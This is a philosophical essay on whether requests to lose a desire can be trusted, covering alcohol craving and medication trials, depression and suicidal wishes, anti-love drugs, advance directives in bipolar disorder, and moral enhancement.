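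Suppose *T* is the value Nora would place on treatment if the craving didn't affect her judgment, *D* is the value she would place on continuing to drink, and *c* is what the craving adds to the appeal of drinking. She asks for treatment only if

*T* > *D* + *c*.

Since *c* is positive, *T* must also be greater than *D*, so she would have asked without the craving too. A refusal shows only that *T* is no greater than *D* + *c*, which could be true even if, without the craving, she would have preferred treatment.

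Charland's argument therefore implies that a request to lose a craving is more credible than a request for the drug. But it is then puzzling that many people with addictions ask to lose a craving, since hardly anyone would if addiction really replaced their stable values with concern for the drug.

Foddy and Savulescu have a simpler reason to accept Nora's request. They think people with addictions can generally decide for themselves. But on their view a refusal is just as valid, and her friend has no special reason to trust the request over it.

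Some requests that seem to be aimed at quitting a drug have another purpose. The philosopher Neil Levy (2018), in *Addiction*, mentions evidence that people may go through withdrawal deliberately to lower their tolerance, so that a smaller dose will then have the same effect. A craving might also influence which kind of help someone asks for. In one of the anorexia cases that Craigie and Davies discuss, the court thought that the illness drove the patient either to refuse treatment or to agree to treatments that probably wouldn't work. In the same way, a drinker could keep asking for a remedy that has already failed twice.

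### Withdrawal, courts and families

The reasoning about Nora's request also fails if something else is pushing her toward treatment with strength *p*. She then makes the request if *T* + *p* > *D* + *c*, and a large *p* can make this true even when she would much rather keep drinking.

Withdrawal can provide such a push. A person who is shaking and sweating may agree to anything that promises relief, including a treatment they would turn down a week later. Krieger endorses Foddy and Savulescu's advice to obtain consent when the person is neither severely intoxicated nor in severe withdrawal. Krieger adds that neither state can compel someone to accept a treatment that starts far enough in the future, but that both can make it hard to think clearly about the treatment.

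A judge may offer treatment as an alternative to prison. Henden, in *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice*, suggests that a choice is voluntary unless the person makes it because they believe they have no acceptable alternative. By that test, a man who accepts naltrexone only because he can't face prison isn't choosing voluntarily. A woman who accepts it after her husband threatens to leave might be choosing voluntarily, if she could accept his leaving but would rather save the marriage. Henden and Bærøe (2015), in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, also prefer to judge case by case, counting some people with heroin addiction as able to consent to a trial and others as unable.

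A threat like that from Nora's husband wouldn't cancel her permission, but it would make her request weaker evidence that she wants to lose the craving. Her doctor could see her alone and ask what she would want if he had promised to stay whatever she decided. The man avoiding prison may only want to pass his drug tests. If so, a treatment he can stop when his sentence ends suits him better than one that changes what he values.

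### When the judgment itself shifts

So far we have assumed that a drinker has one opinion about drinking, which a craving distorts. Levy thinks the opinion itself changes. He argues in *Addiction as a disorder of belief* (2014) that people with addictions often judge, when they use a drug, that using it is best, all things considered. Obtaining an illegal drug can involve finding money, contacting a dealer and driving somewhere private. People adjust these plans to ordinary incentives, which makes it hard to believe that an irresistible urge drives every step. But the same people also put time and effort into avoiding the drug. Levy concludes that their judgment about whether to use it changes over time, and that they hold it sincerely each time.

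Levy's explanation involves dopamine, which he thinks signals a gap between what the brain predicted and what it encountered. In the classic experiments he cites, monkeys' dopamine activity spiked when they received an unexpected squirt of juice. Once they had learned that a light or tone came before the juice, the spike came at that cue instead, because the juice was no longer a surprise. Addictive drugs raise dopamine by their chemical action, so on his account the brain keeps registering them as better than expected, however often the person has taken them.

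Reminders of the drug can then lead someone who has given it up along what Levy calls the "garden path". Applied to a drinker, it might go like this:

1. She meets an old drinking companion and feels, without knowing why, that an evening together would be fun.
2. They go to a bar they used to like, which has stronger associations with drinking.
3. Drinking now seems more worthwhile than it did that morning.
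4. She finds an exception to her resolution, such as having had an especially stressful day.
5. She concludes that, just this once, she ought to drink.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug while wanting not to, but this woman has, for the moment, lost the desire to abstain. If her friend reminds her that she asked for help last week, she may sincerely reply that she was in a gloomy mood and no longer sees the need.

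Levy denies that she has simply changed her mind, because she hasn't learned anything she failed to consider when she made her resolution. That gives her friend a reason to regard last week's request as a better guide to her values. But she can still withdraw her permission, so the friend should stop for now and ask again after the evening.

Levy's observation about behavior is more secure than his neuroscience. He admits that the general theory of the brain he relies on is somewhat speculative. He also reports evidence that reminders of drugs and of other rewards produce dopamine responses of similar size. If so, he says, the shift may be the same kind that occurs in ordinary weakness of will. A request for help also does not always express the person's better judgment. Someone who swears off wine with a hangover on Sunday morning is in a passing state too, and may reasonably think by Wednesday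 that they overreacted.

### The best time to ask

*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment by Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues that measured how much a passing state can affect choices. For eight weeks, the researchers studied 13 people who had stopped using heroin and were taking a substitute, buprenorphine. Either just before or just after taking a dose, participants made real choices between various sums of money and an extra dose in five days' time, when their next regular dose would be overdue.

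The timing of the question didn't affect when participants would receive the extra dose or how much they would need it. But they valued it at a median of $60 when craving and $35 when they had just taken a dose. When they were craving and could have the extra dose immediately, they valued it at $75.

If $60 was the right value, people who had just taken a dose undervalued the extra one by about 40 percent. But craving may have inflated the $60. In *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, a study of snacks, hungry people bid 20 cents too much for food they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for food they would eat when hungry. So people in either state misjudge what they will want in the other. The buprenorphine study was also very small, and its dollar figures don't show how far a drinker would misjudge a future craving.

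A drinker who feels no craving on Monday might ask for too little help because they underestimate how strong the craving will be on Friday. Or they might make the opposite mistake and agree too quickly to lose the craving for good, because they can't feel at that moment what they like about wine. Someone who asks during a craving has a better idea of what they would be giving up, but may be too distracted to take in the treatment's side effects.

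A doctor could therefore explain the treatment fully when the drinker is sober and comfortable, then ask again during a craving. If the drinker still wants treatment with a bottle in sight, a calm mood can't explain the request. If the answers differ, the doctor can start with a treatment that is easy to stop. Nobody seems to know how often the answers would differ, since Charland (2020) found a puzzling lack of clinical research on decision-making capacity in addiction.

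### What a doctor can offer

Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, studied 108 people in Copenhagen who had asked for professional help with their drinking. They had to pass a breath test at 0.5 parts per thousand, Denmark's limit for driving, before they could sign the consent form. All the participants had obesity, and 85 percent had a severe alcohol use disorder.

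For 26 weeks, half of them received weekly injections of semaglutide and half received salt water. Both groups could also have up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy, in which a nurse worked with them on their motivation, their cravings and the thoughts people use to give themselves permission to drink, such as an excuse about a stressful day like the one on Levy's garden path.

Participants began with about 17 heavy drinking days in 30. By the end, the placebo group had about nine and the semaglutide group about five. *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026), a statement from the US National Institutes of Health, calls the semaglutide group's improvement a "41.1% reduction", but the share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points, from about 57 percent to about 16 percent, which is a much larger reduction than 41.1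 percent.

On a craving scale from 0 to 30, scores fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with placebo. A drinker who asks for a weaker craving therefore has some reason to try the drug, but people injected with salt water improved about two thirds as much. Some of the improvement may begin when people ask for help. The researchers knew from earlier studies that a telephone screening can lead people to drink less, so they based their starting figures on the heaviest 30-day period in the 40 days before enrollment.

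Participants wore blindfolds and headphones during injections so that they wouldn't hear the click of a semaglutide pen. Many probably guessed what they were getting anyway, because 57 percent of the semaglutide group had nausea, compared with 7 percent of the placebo group. Five people on placebo left the trial because they had been prescribed semaglutide. They evidently wanted the drug badly enough to look for it elsewhere, though perhaps to lose weight.

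Alcohol causes the brain to release its own opioids, so blocking opioid receptors with naltrexone makes drinking less rewarding. A person may still crave the first glass, but the craving can weaken over time. Klausen and colleagues cite an analysis in which long-acting naltrexone prevented about 1.2 heavy drinking days a month compared with placebo. In their own trial of semaglutide, the difference works out to about four days, but the trials enrolled different kinds of people. They also estimate that 4.3 people need to take semaglutide for one more to drop two levels on a scale of drinking risk, compared with seven or more for approved medicines. The uncertainty range for the 4.3 is 2.3 to 30.3, so semaglutide could turn out to be worse than those medicines.

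Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that also affects brain areas involved in appetite and reward. Researchers don't fully understand how this reduces drinking. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* reports that a related drug, exenatide, reduces the response of reward areas to alcohol cues. If semaglutide does the same, and Levy is right that such cues shift people's judgments, the drug could help a drinker stick to a judgment they've already made. That would be easier to defend than giving them new values.

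### Losing desires that nobody asked to lose

People can also lose part of a craving without having asked to. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) recruited 48 people with the disorder, excluding anyone who was seeking treatment or trying to cut down. For nine weeks, half received low weekly doses of semaglutide and half a placebo.

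Before treatment and again near the end, participants came to a laboratory and were offered their favorite drink. They could earn money by delaying the first drink for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they pleased. Those on semaglutide drank less than the placebo group and had lower peak breath alcohol levels, although only 25 people had complete data. In daily life, they had weaker cravings and fewer drinks on the days when they drank. But they drank on about as many days as the placebo group, and in the laboratory they did not delay the first drink any longer.

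These participants had agreed to take part in an alcohol trial, but many other people take semaglutide for diabetes or weight loss. Hendershot and colleagues say that far more people with alcohol use disorder already take drugs of this type than take an approved medicine for their drinking. A patient who asks only to lose weight and then loses interest in wine has not requested that second change. Most patients may be pleased, but their doctors should still warn them, because some would rather keep enjoying wine.

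A drinker who asks for semaglutide might also lose interest in food. In the Copenhagen trial, 35 percent of the semaglutide group lost their appetite, compared with 15 percent of the placebo group, and 24 percent developed an aversion to food, compared with 2 percent. These effects were mostly mild and temporary, and they may have pleased people with obesity, who lost an average of 11.2 kilograms on semaglutide and 2.2 on placebo. But a drinker who wants to keep enjoying food should know about them.

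Losing weight could be dangerous for someone who is already thin. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* lists a Baltimore trial that accepts people with a body mass index as low as 23, which is in the normal range, so doctors may soon know more about how these drugs affect drinkers without obesity.

The evidence on smoking is mixed. Among 13 smokers in the American trial, those on semaglutide cut down more than those on placebo, but among the 31 smokers in Copenhagen there was no clear difference between the two groups.

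Neither trial found a general loss of enjoyment. Depression scores didn't change significantly in the American trial, and participants in Copenhagen rated their psychological health slightly higher with semaglutide than with placebo. But a few people could feel flat without changing the average much, and neither trial reports whether participants still cared about particular things such as cooking or music.

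Addiction can also dull other pleasures before treatment starts. Recovery Research Institute's *Alternative non-drug rewarding activities associated with lower opioid craving and use* explains that repeated opioid use can make everyday treats such as ice cream less enjoyable, and that this may persist in people taking buprenorphine or methadone. If someone in treatment no longer enjoys cooking, a helper needs to know how they felt about it before treatment to judge whether the medicine is to blame.

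### How easily can the person undo it?

How firm a drinker's request should be can vary by treatment, depending partly on what they can do if they change their mind.

| Arrangement | What someone can do if they change their mind |
|---|---|
| Daily naltrexone tablet | Skip the next one; the effect wears off within a few days |
| Weekly semaglutide injection | Decline the next one; the drug takes about five weeks to leave the body |
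| Monthly naltrexone injection | Wait for the rest of the month |
| Naltrexone implant | Wait for months, or ask a surgeon to remove it |
| Gambling self-exclusion | Wait for the term to end, or find a site outside the scheme |

The freedom to stop daily tablets also lets someone on the garden path skip one before going out. A monthly injection or an implant prevents this, because one decision on a good day lasts through many bad days. But the buprenorphine experiment is a reason for caution, since people deciding on a good day may misjudge what the bad days will be like. If a drinker starts with tablets but keeps skipping them and regretting it, they will have good evidence from experience that they need something longer-lasting.

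Gambling self-exclusion restricts people without changing what they want. GAMSTOP, Britain's national scheme for online gambling, lets people bar themselves from licensed sites for between six months and five years, and they can't cancel early. They may want to cancel the whole time, and some will turn to unlicensed sites. An implant is harder to get around, but it also acts on the reward itself, so it needs clearer permission.

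Few people use either kind of help. About one in 900 customers of a British betting firm locked an account in a given week, by Sugden's figures. Hendershot and colleagues report that fewer than 10 percent of Americans with alcohol use disorder had treatment in the past year, and that fewer than 2 percent took medication for it. Some of the others may not want to lose the craving. But many haven't heard of the medicines or feel ashamed to ask, so these numbers don't show how many would ask if a doctor raised the subject.

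### Should asking need less capacity than refusing?

Craigie and Davies describe the case of Ms X, a young Englishwoman with severe anorexia and alcohol dependence. The court found that she lacked capacity to make decisions about her anorexia but had capacity to make decisions about her drinking. One reason was that she took account of the calories in alcohol. Craigie and Davies find this puzzling, because the court thought her fear of gaining weight deprived her of capacity in relation to anorexia. They suspect that value judgments about the two conditions influence how courts apply the test for capacity.

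If courts treated alcohol as they treat anorexia, they would find that some drinkers lack the capacity to refuse treatment. It might then seem harsh to say that the same drinkers can't validly ask for it. A craving makes a request for treatment more credible and a refusal less credible, and accepting help usually carries less risk than going without it. English common law once allowed a stricter test of capacity for riskier decisions. Craigie and Davies say that under the present law, higher stakes matter only if they make the decision more complex.

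A drinker who understands naltrexone well enough to accept it also understands it well enough to decline it, because both are answers to the same question. A doctor who required less capacity for accepting than for declining would end up questioning patients' capacity mainly when they disagreed with the doctor.

A craving can bias a person towards refusing treatment, so the doctor has a reason to ask again after a refusal, perhaps on a day when the craving is weaker. But a person who asks for the treatment must still understand it. A drinker may sincerely want the craving gone without knowing that the drug could also make food less enjoyable.

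The argument from risk is better, but it doesn't always favor the request. Agreeing to take a tablet risks little if the person can stop the next day, so a modest understanding is enough. Requesting an operation to remove a craving permanently could be riskier than refusing one, since a person who refuses can still agree a year later. Requesting the operation should therefore require more capacity than requesting tablets.

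If a drinker lacks capacity, English law still allows doctors to treat them in their best interests, and the drinker's request is good evidence of what they want. But the doctors can't then claim to have consent, and have to justify the treatment by showing that it is likely to do the drinker good.

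## Can a request made in depression or crisis be relied on?

A drinker's request to lose a craving is easier to believe because the craving itself discourages him from asking. Depression can instead produce a request that the person would never make when well. A severely depressed woman might ask a friend to help her stop wanting to die, and an hour later ask for help to stop caring about her children, because caring about them hurts. The friend should act on the first request and be very wary of the second, although she makes both in the same mood.

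### Knowing the facts but not believing in a future

A doctor who doubts such a request usually checks whether the patient has decision-making capacity. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) reviewed 17 publications on how depression affects this capacity. In one psychiatric hospital, 31 percent of 67 inpatients with depression lacked the capacity to decide about their treatment. Physicians judged that 22 percent of another 96 inpatients, most of whom had major depression, couldn't consent to or refuse electroconvulsive therapy. But a physician who relied on clinical experience alone thought only one of 35 depressed inpatients lacked capacity. The figures vary with how ill the patients are and how carefully anyone checks, but in each study most patients could decide.

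When depression impairs capacity, it mainly affects appreciation. A patient may understand that a treatment helps most people but be certain that it won't help her. The standard interview for measuring capacity often misses this. In one study of 40 severely depressed patients, none scored below the midpoint of the scale for appreciation. Hindmarch and colleagues suspect that the interview is at fault. It takes its definition of appreciation from American court rulings, and the more detailed ones concerned patients with schizophrenia, who often had delusions or denied being ill. Depressed patients may readily agree that they are ill but still be unable to imagine getting better.

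Their answers can also sound sensible. The psychiatrists Paul Appelbaum and Loren Roth warned in 1982 that depression is hard to recognize behind a refusal of treatment because it looks like "just the way I would think if it happened to me." *Difficult Capacity Cases*, a report of interviews with general-hospital psychiatrists, describes an older patient with kidney disease who wanted to stop dialysis. Some psychiatrists judged whether depression had impaired such a choice by considering how they would see things in the patient's position, which makes the judgment depend partly on their own values.

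Owen, Martin and Gergel (2018), in *Misevaluating the Future*, suggest looking more specifically at how a person judges their future. They interviewed six people with severe depression, six with milder depression and six with mania, all facing decisions about treatment. Those with milder depression often expected a bleak future but could imagine treatment improving it, whereas those with severe depression couldn't. One severely depressed patient remembered having been well and agreed that treatment had probably been the reason, but was sure it couldn't work again. Patients with mania made the opposite mistake. They remembered their past episodes accurately but expected only good things, so the past seemed irrelevant to them.

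A doctor can look for this by asking, "You got better last time, so what would stop it happening again?" The study is too small to show how well the question works, and the same psychiatrist selected the patients, rated their symptoms and interviewed them. But its findings are consistent with those of *Temporal discounting in major depressive disorder*, in which people who were currently depressed gave large future rewards less weight than people who had recovered, and the effect was stronger in those with more severe symptoms, particularly hopelessness.

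*The ability to value*, from 2024, describes a severely depressed young person who has no hope for the future and so refuses life-saving treatment. The patient can explain the facts, compare the options and state a preference, but the doctor may still reasonably doubt their capacity. The paper proposes that such patients have sometimes lost the ability to value things. That seems right about some patients, but a doctor could easily mistake unusual values for an inability to value. The risk is smaller if the doctor knows what mattered to the patient before the illness.

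### "Help me stop wanting to die"

When someone in a low mood asks to have a desire changed, a helper can consider whether the mood produced the request, whether the person would still make it after recovering, and whether they could undo the change.

The woman's depression causes her wish to die, but not her request to lose that wish, which she makes in spite of the depression. She will also very probably stand by the request when she recovers. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, quote someone who often comes out of an episode "extraordinarily grateful" not to have died by suicide, but who becomes convinced when the illness returns that the suicidal thoughts are "my true desires." Keeping the woman safe tonight also takes away very few of her options, because she can think about her life again tomorrow.

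Her friend should therefore act at once, by staying with her and helping her reach a crisis line, a doctor or the emergency services. Nobody needs to decide first whether she has capacity. She has asked for safety and relief, not for new values, and treating her depression may bring back what she used to care about.

The case is harder if she takes the request back. *Suicide risk assessment*, from 2026, describes an approach on which doctors may use coercion only if the patient lacks capacity, and not merely because the risk of suicide seems high. This protects people from doctors who overestimate risk. But it depends on assessing capacity well, and an interview that misses hopelessness would leave some very ill people without protection. A doctor who takes this approach should ask what the patient thinks her future could be like, as well as whether she understands the treatment.

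### How long does the wish last?

*Suicidal Ideation After Discharge From Psychiatric Hospital*, also from 2026, asked 36 people up to five times a day for ten days whether they were thinking about taking their lives. They reported at least some such thoughts in 49 percent of 1,073 surveys, but people differed widely. Eight never reported the thoughts, and about two thirds of the variation was between participants rather than within the same person over time. The average intensity didn't change significantly over the ten days, so these results don't support telling everyone that the thoughts will pass within a week.

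Over a longer period, suicidal thoughts do come and go. *Analyzing Trends in Suicidal Thoughts Among Patients With Psychosis in India* followed 14 people for about 11 months on average. They reported such thoughts in 521 of 3,253 surveys (about 16 percent), and the number varied widely from month to month and person to person.

Both studies are small, and they recorded thoughts about suicide, which people can have without wanting to die, so neither shows how long a wish to die usually lasts. But the results fit a symptom that rises and falls better than a settled judgment about whether life is worth living. They support protecting someone now, treating the illness and asking again later. "Temporary" should mean months of support, not one night, since *Trajectory Analysis of Suicidal Ideation in Spanish College Students* notes that many studies have found that the first six months are the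 critical period for a new attempt.

Some people have these thoughts for much longer and may need longer treatment, but that doesn't justify a lasting change to their values. A treatment that permanently prevented someone from weighing up whether to go on living would do far more than the woman asked, and for many people it would outlast the problem.

### "Help me stop caring about them"

Her request to stop caring about her children does worse on all three questions. Depression often brings guilt and a sense of worthlessness, and a mother who believes she is ruining her children's lives will find it painful to love them, so her depression probably produced the request. Once she recovers, she is likely to be horrified that she made it. But if someone had granted it before then, she would have little reason to want the change undone, and much of the harm would fall on her children.

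Caring about other people may also help keep her alive. One person in the survey by Gergel and colleagues wanted a care plan written while they were well, partly because they knew then how bad a suicide would be for their family.

The philosopher Carl Elliott raised another worry, about research on severely depressed people. Some may know a study's risks and believe that the risks apply to them, but not care what happens to them. Elliott thinks we can't hold such people accountable for agreeing to take part. Hindmarch and colleagues reply that it is unclear how this differs from low self-esteem, which is common and doesn't by itself remove capacity. Even so, a doctor should be suspicious if the mother accepts a dangerous treatment and seems not to care what happens to her.

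The friend can still respond to the need behind her request. If she means "I can't bear feeling guilty any more," she needs treatment for depression. If she means "I can't look after them this week," somebody else can take over their care. Her doctor should also warn her that some people on antidepressants find their feelings blunted, including their feelings for others, and should ask about this later. Otherwise the treatment might accidentally do part of what she asked for.

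Some people who want to care less are not depressed. A nurse who lies awake over every patient, or a man whose brother keeps borrowing money, could sensibly want some distance. Their requests are more credible if they make them on good days too and want to care less rather than stop caring.

### "Help me stop loving her"

Suppose Tom's partner, Anna, leaves him in March and makes it clear that she won't come back. In April he is barely sleeping, and he asks a doctor for a drug to make him stop loving her.

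No existing drug can reliably do that. Earp, Wudarczyk and colleagues (2013), in *If I Could Just Stop Loving You*, describe experiments on prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. Drugs that blocked oxytocin or dopamine stopped females from coming to prefer the males they had mated with. Blocking dopamine in males that already had a mate made them more receptive to other females. Earp and colleagues knew of no study that measured how such drugs affect romantic attachment in people. They nevertheless propose four conditions that together make the strongest case for using an "anti-love" drug:

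1. *Harm.* The love is clearly harmful and needs to end one way or another.
2. *Consent.* The person wants to use the drug.
3. *Higher-order goals.* The drug would help the person follow their higher-order goals instead of their lower-order feelings.
4. *Necessity.* The person might be psychologically unable to overcome the feelings without it.

Their main example is Bonnie, who knew she had to leave her violent husband but kept falling in love with him again when he apologized. They think similar reasoning applies to someone in despair over a love that has no prospect of being returned. How well it applies to Tom depends largely on when he asks.

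Tom's love hurts in April, but it isn't clear that anybody needs to end it. It may fade, or turn into something he is glad to keep. Bonnie's love exposed her to more violence every month, but Tom loses little by waiting unless he is in danger. If he is, he needs urgent help with that danger, not a drug to end his love for Anna.

Tom wants the drug, but Earp and colleagues note that romantic rejection regularly leads to depression, so the doctor should find out whether he is depressed. If he is so depressed that he can't imagine ever being happy again, the doctor should treat the depression first. If he is only heartbroken, he can probably consent. *Misaligned hope and conviction in health care* explains that under English law, a patient lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to decide, so being too gloomy about his love life wouldn't by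 itself mean that Tom lacks capacity.

The condition about higher-order goals is harder to check. Tom says he wants to stop loving Anna, but he may only want to stop hurting. Long (2025), in *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy*, describes a man called Brett who is generally happy with his girlfriend, Tiffany. When she does something forgivable, he breaks up with her in anger and takes an anti-love drug so that he won't go back. He would have preferred to stay if he had thought about it calmly, but the drug makes his decision permanent. Long concludes that someone should screen these requests, perhaps a doctor or a counselor who helps people work out what they value, though he admits that outsiders can't easily tell which of a person's desires is the higher-order one.

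Long defends anti-love drugs as a way for people to stick to a decision to leave. Tom made no such decision, since Anna left him. He has no relationship to go back to, so the drug would protect him from grief rather than weakness of will. That makes Long's defense much less useful to him.

Tom doesn't clearly meet the necessity condition, because he has barely had time to try anything else. Earp and colleagues mention alternatives such as keeping some distance from the other person and deleting their emails. They also wonder whether the condition is too strict, since some suffering teaches people nothing. I think it is reasonable to ask Tom to wait a few months, but cruel to make him wait ten years to prove that he couldn't manage alone. In April, he clearly meets only the consent condition. If he still can't work or see his friends the following spring, has tried therapy, and has said the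 same thing on good days and bad, he could meet all four.

Danaher, in *The Vice of In-Principlism and the Harmfulness of Love*, objects that the harm condition is redundant. If "harmful" just means whatever the person really doesn't want, the condition adds nothing to consent. And Earp and colleagues don't insist on an objective standard, because they would let a competent adult use the drug against same-sex attraction even though they don't consider that attraction harmful. Danaher would drop the condition and say more about when to respect a person's judgment about what they want. He is right that Tom can give permission without proving harm. But the doctor also needs a reason to prescribe, and that depends partly on how badly the love is damaging Tom's life.

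The four conditions don't cover whether Tom could reverse the change, which matters in Brett's case. If the drug wore off after a month, Brett could reconsider, and Tom could find out whether he missed loving Anna. So, as with treatments for craving, a doctor should prefer a drug that wears off. *Chemical Breakups*, a later chapter by Earp and Savulescu, adds that any anti-love drug should accompany suitable psychological and social help.

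A milder treatment may be closer to what Tom wants. Nautilus, a science magazine, describes a therapy in which patients take propranolol, a drug usually prescribed for the heart, an hour before each session. They write an account of what happened and read it aloud once a week for four to six weeks. The therapy aims to keep the memory but remove its traumatic side. "Who would want to forget their love story?" asks Brunet, one of the researchers. Some people would want to, but if Tom isn't sure, he can try this therapy first.

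### Asking before the next episode

People whose illness comes in episodes can make their requests while they are well. The psychiatrist Abraham Rudnick, whose proposal Hindmarch and colleagues discuss, would ask people who have recovered from depression how they want doctors to treat any future episode. He would then compare their answer with what they say when depressed. Rudnick concedes that this can't help someone in a first episode.

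A self-binding directive goes further. In it, a person asks for treatment during a future episode even if they refuse it at the time. Suppose Ruth has bipolar disorder, and in her last two manic episodes she stopped sleeping, spent her savings and turned away everyone who tried to help. While she is well, she and her psychiatrist could write down:

- the signs that an episode has begun, such as three nights without sleep and large purchases
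- which treatments she accepts, including a stay in hospital, and which she rules out
- who decides that she has lost the capacity to refuse, and who can check that decision
- when the treatment must end, such as when she regains capacity or after three weeks, whichever comes sooner

If the listed signs appear, someone should assess Ruth's capacity rather than assume she has lost it. Being in hospital doesn't show that she has lost it either. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, a review of 30 publications, found evidence that some inpatients retain capacity. When Ruth is well again, she can rewrite or cancel the directive.

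In the Netherlands, the Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, which took effect in 2020, lets a patient draw up a directive with a clinician that states when compulsory care should begin, what it may include and how long it may last. A judge still has to authorize the care.

The most difficult choice is when to step in. People write these directives because treatment came too late last time, so some researchers would let a directive apply whether or not the person has capacity, or once risk reaches a certain level. But if clinicians act at the earliest sign, they may override someone who can still decide. If Ruth still has capacity, her refusal is an ordinary change of mind, with all the authority that present dissent usually has. Waiting until she loses capacity avoids that problem but delays treatment somewhat.

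Gergel and colleagues think the drawback may be small, because people with bipolar disorder describe a definite shift in their thinking when they become severely ill. Their evidence comes from an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list of about 20,000 people in late 2017. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77 percent thought a "self-binding statement" was a good idea, 10 percent thought it wasn't, and 13 percent were undecided. The researchers then analyzed the reasons 565 of these respondents gave.

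| Reason or concern | In favor (463) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking can be valid when I'm ill | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Problems with writing or using the directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Threat to rights, autonomy or self-respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |

One supporter already gives staff permission to detain them if necessary, and said, "It gives back the power to me." An opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," and claimed a right to make bad decisions. Others worried that they would change their minds and forget to update the document, or that controlling relatives would misuse it. A third of the 565 participants had been detained, and they were slightly more likely than the rest to be in favor.

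The 77 percent is weaker support than it looks. Only about one in 18 people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, counting carers. The question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which invites agreement much as Sunstein's question about self-control did. It also asked whether others should respect a person's care plan if the person later disagrees with it, without mentioning forced treatment, so some respondents may have been thinking of a plan that *refuses* certain drugs. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier paper on the same survey, reports that many wanted to refuse treatments as well as request them. It also found that 88 percent wanted to plan their care in advance but 64 percent hadn't done so.

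The reasons they gave are more persuasive than the percentages, because many respondents had been through several episodes and knew what they were like. But a shift that is obvious to Ruth in hindsight may not be obvious to a doctor who meets her on its second day. Drawing on the interviews by Owen and colleagues, the doctor could ask her what she thinks she can learn about this episode from her past ones. If she remembers them clearly but insists that they have nothing to do with her now, that is some evidence that she has lost capacity.

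One opponent in the survey enjoyed mania, felt productive during it, and thought severe depression did far more damage. A directive can accommodate that person by covering depression but not mania. It would be much harder to accommodate them with a treatment that permanently flattened their moods. Ruth's directive asks others to override her for a few weeks so that she can go back to living by her own values, and she can judge afterwards whether they did it well. If she wanted to lose her highs permanently, she would need to make a separate request while well and consider what she likes about them.

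## Can someone ask to be made a better person?

In her directive, Ruth asks other people to help her return to values she already has, but some people ask for help in acquiring values they have never had. Walter, who runs a small building firm, shouts at his apprentices and asks an old friend to help him become a better person. He might want to shout less, to lose the contempt that makes him shout, or to start caring what happens to the apprentices, which he currently doesn't.

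A *moral enhancement* is an intervention meant to give someone morally better motives or conduct. Parents and teachers have always attempted this, but philosophers have mostly argued about drugs and other biomedical methods. Walter's request differs from a drinker's because his apprentices may gain more from it than he does. If someone changed him without asking, for the apprentices' sake, their excuse would be that they were protecting other people, so they wouldn't be acting paternalistically.

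### Weakening a bad motive

Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, uses a narrower definition based on motives rather than conduct. A person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that can be expected to leave her with better motives overall than she would otherwise have had. One of her motives may get worse as long as the whole set improves.

People disagree about which motives are good, with some philosophers prizing sympathy and others correct reasoning. More sympathy might improve a callous person but not someone whom sympathy already overwhelms. Douglas tries to avoid these problems by considering only what he calls counter-moral emotions, which are plainly bad motives or get in the way of good ones. His examples are an aversion to certain racial groups and an impulse toward violent aggression. Even aggression can be necessary, such as when someone is attacking a stranger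 in the street, so he claims only that weakening such an emotion would sometimes be an improvement.

He then imagines a man called Smith who can take a pill that weakens one of these emotions. Without it, Smith will have some bad motives. The pill has no side effects, and Smith can choose freely and would choose it for the best possible reasons. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If Smith takes the pill, he can expect to have better motives.
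2. That gives him a moral reason to take it, just as a woman called Jones would have a moral reason to make the same change through reflection and effort.
3. The usual objections don't give him a good reason to refuse.
4. So Smith may permissibly take the pill.

Douglas spends most of the paper on the third premise. Michael Sandel objects that people who enhance themselves fail to accept what they have been given, but it is hard to see why Smith should accept his own racism. Other critics call biomedical methods unnatural. If they mean artificial, so is education, and if they mean unfamiliar, so is every new medicine. Smith might lose something central to his personality, but he has reason to preserve it only if it has some value. As for his freedom, a pill that quiets an impulse he never chose seems to leave him freer to act on his good motives.

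A less obvious objection is that good people are easy to exploit. Douglas imagines two fishermen, Jack and Jim, who agree to limit their catches. Jim is selfish and can tell what kind of person Jack is. If Jack will overfish, Jim does better by respecting the limit, with a payoff of 5 instead of 1. If Jack will respect the limit, Jim does better by overfishing, with 11 instead of 10. Jack's good character therefore leads Jim to cheat. Douglas replies that slightly different payoffs produce the opposite result, so there is no general reason to expect better motives to cause more cheating.

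The argument is convincing about Smith, but Douglas has made Smith's case very easy. He only wanted to refute the claim that biomedical enhancement is always wrong, and one imaginary exception is enough for that. Walter, unlike Smith, has no pill without side effects. His temper may also make him yell in time when an apprentice steps under a crane.

### Should anyone have to take it?

John Stuart Mill defended a role for government in education in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), where he wrote that "those who most need to be made wiser and better, usually desire it least." Walter at least knows that something is wrong, but a man who enjoys humiliating his apprentices probably won't ask for help.

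The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu used a similar thought to argue for compulsion in their 2008 essay *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*. As science advances, they argued, it becomes easier for a small group, or even one person, to kill huge numbers of people. Making people cleverer would give more of them that power, so humanity also urgently needs better motives. They suggested that safe moral enhancements, if anyone develops them, should be obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who need them are the least likely to take them.

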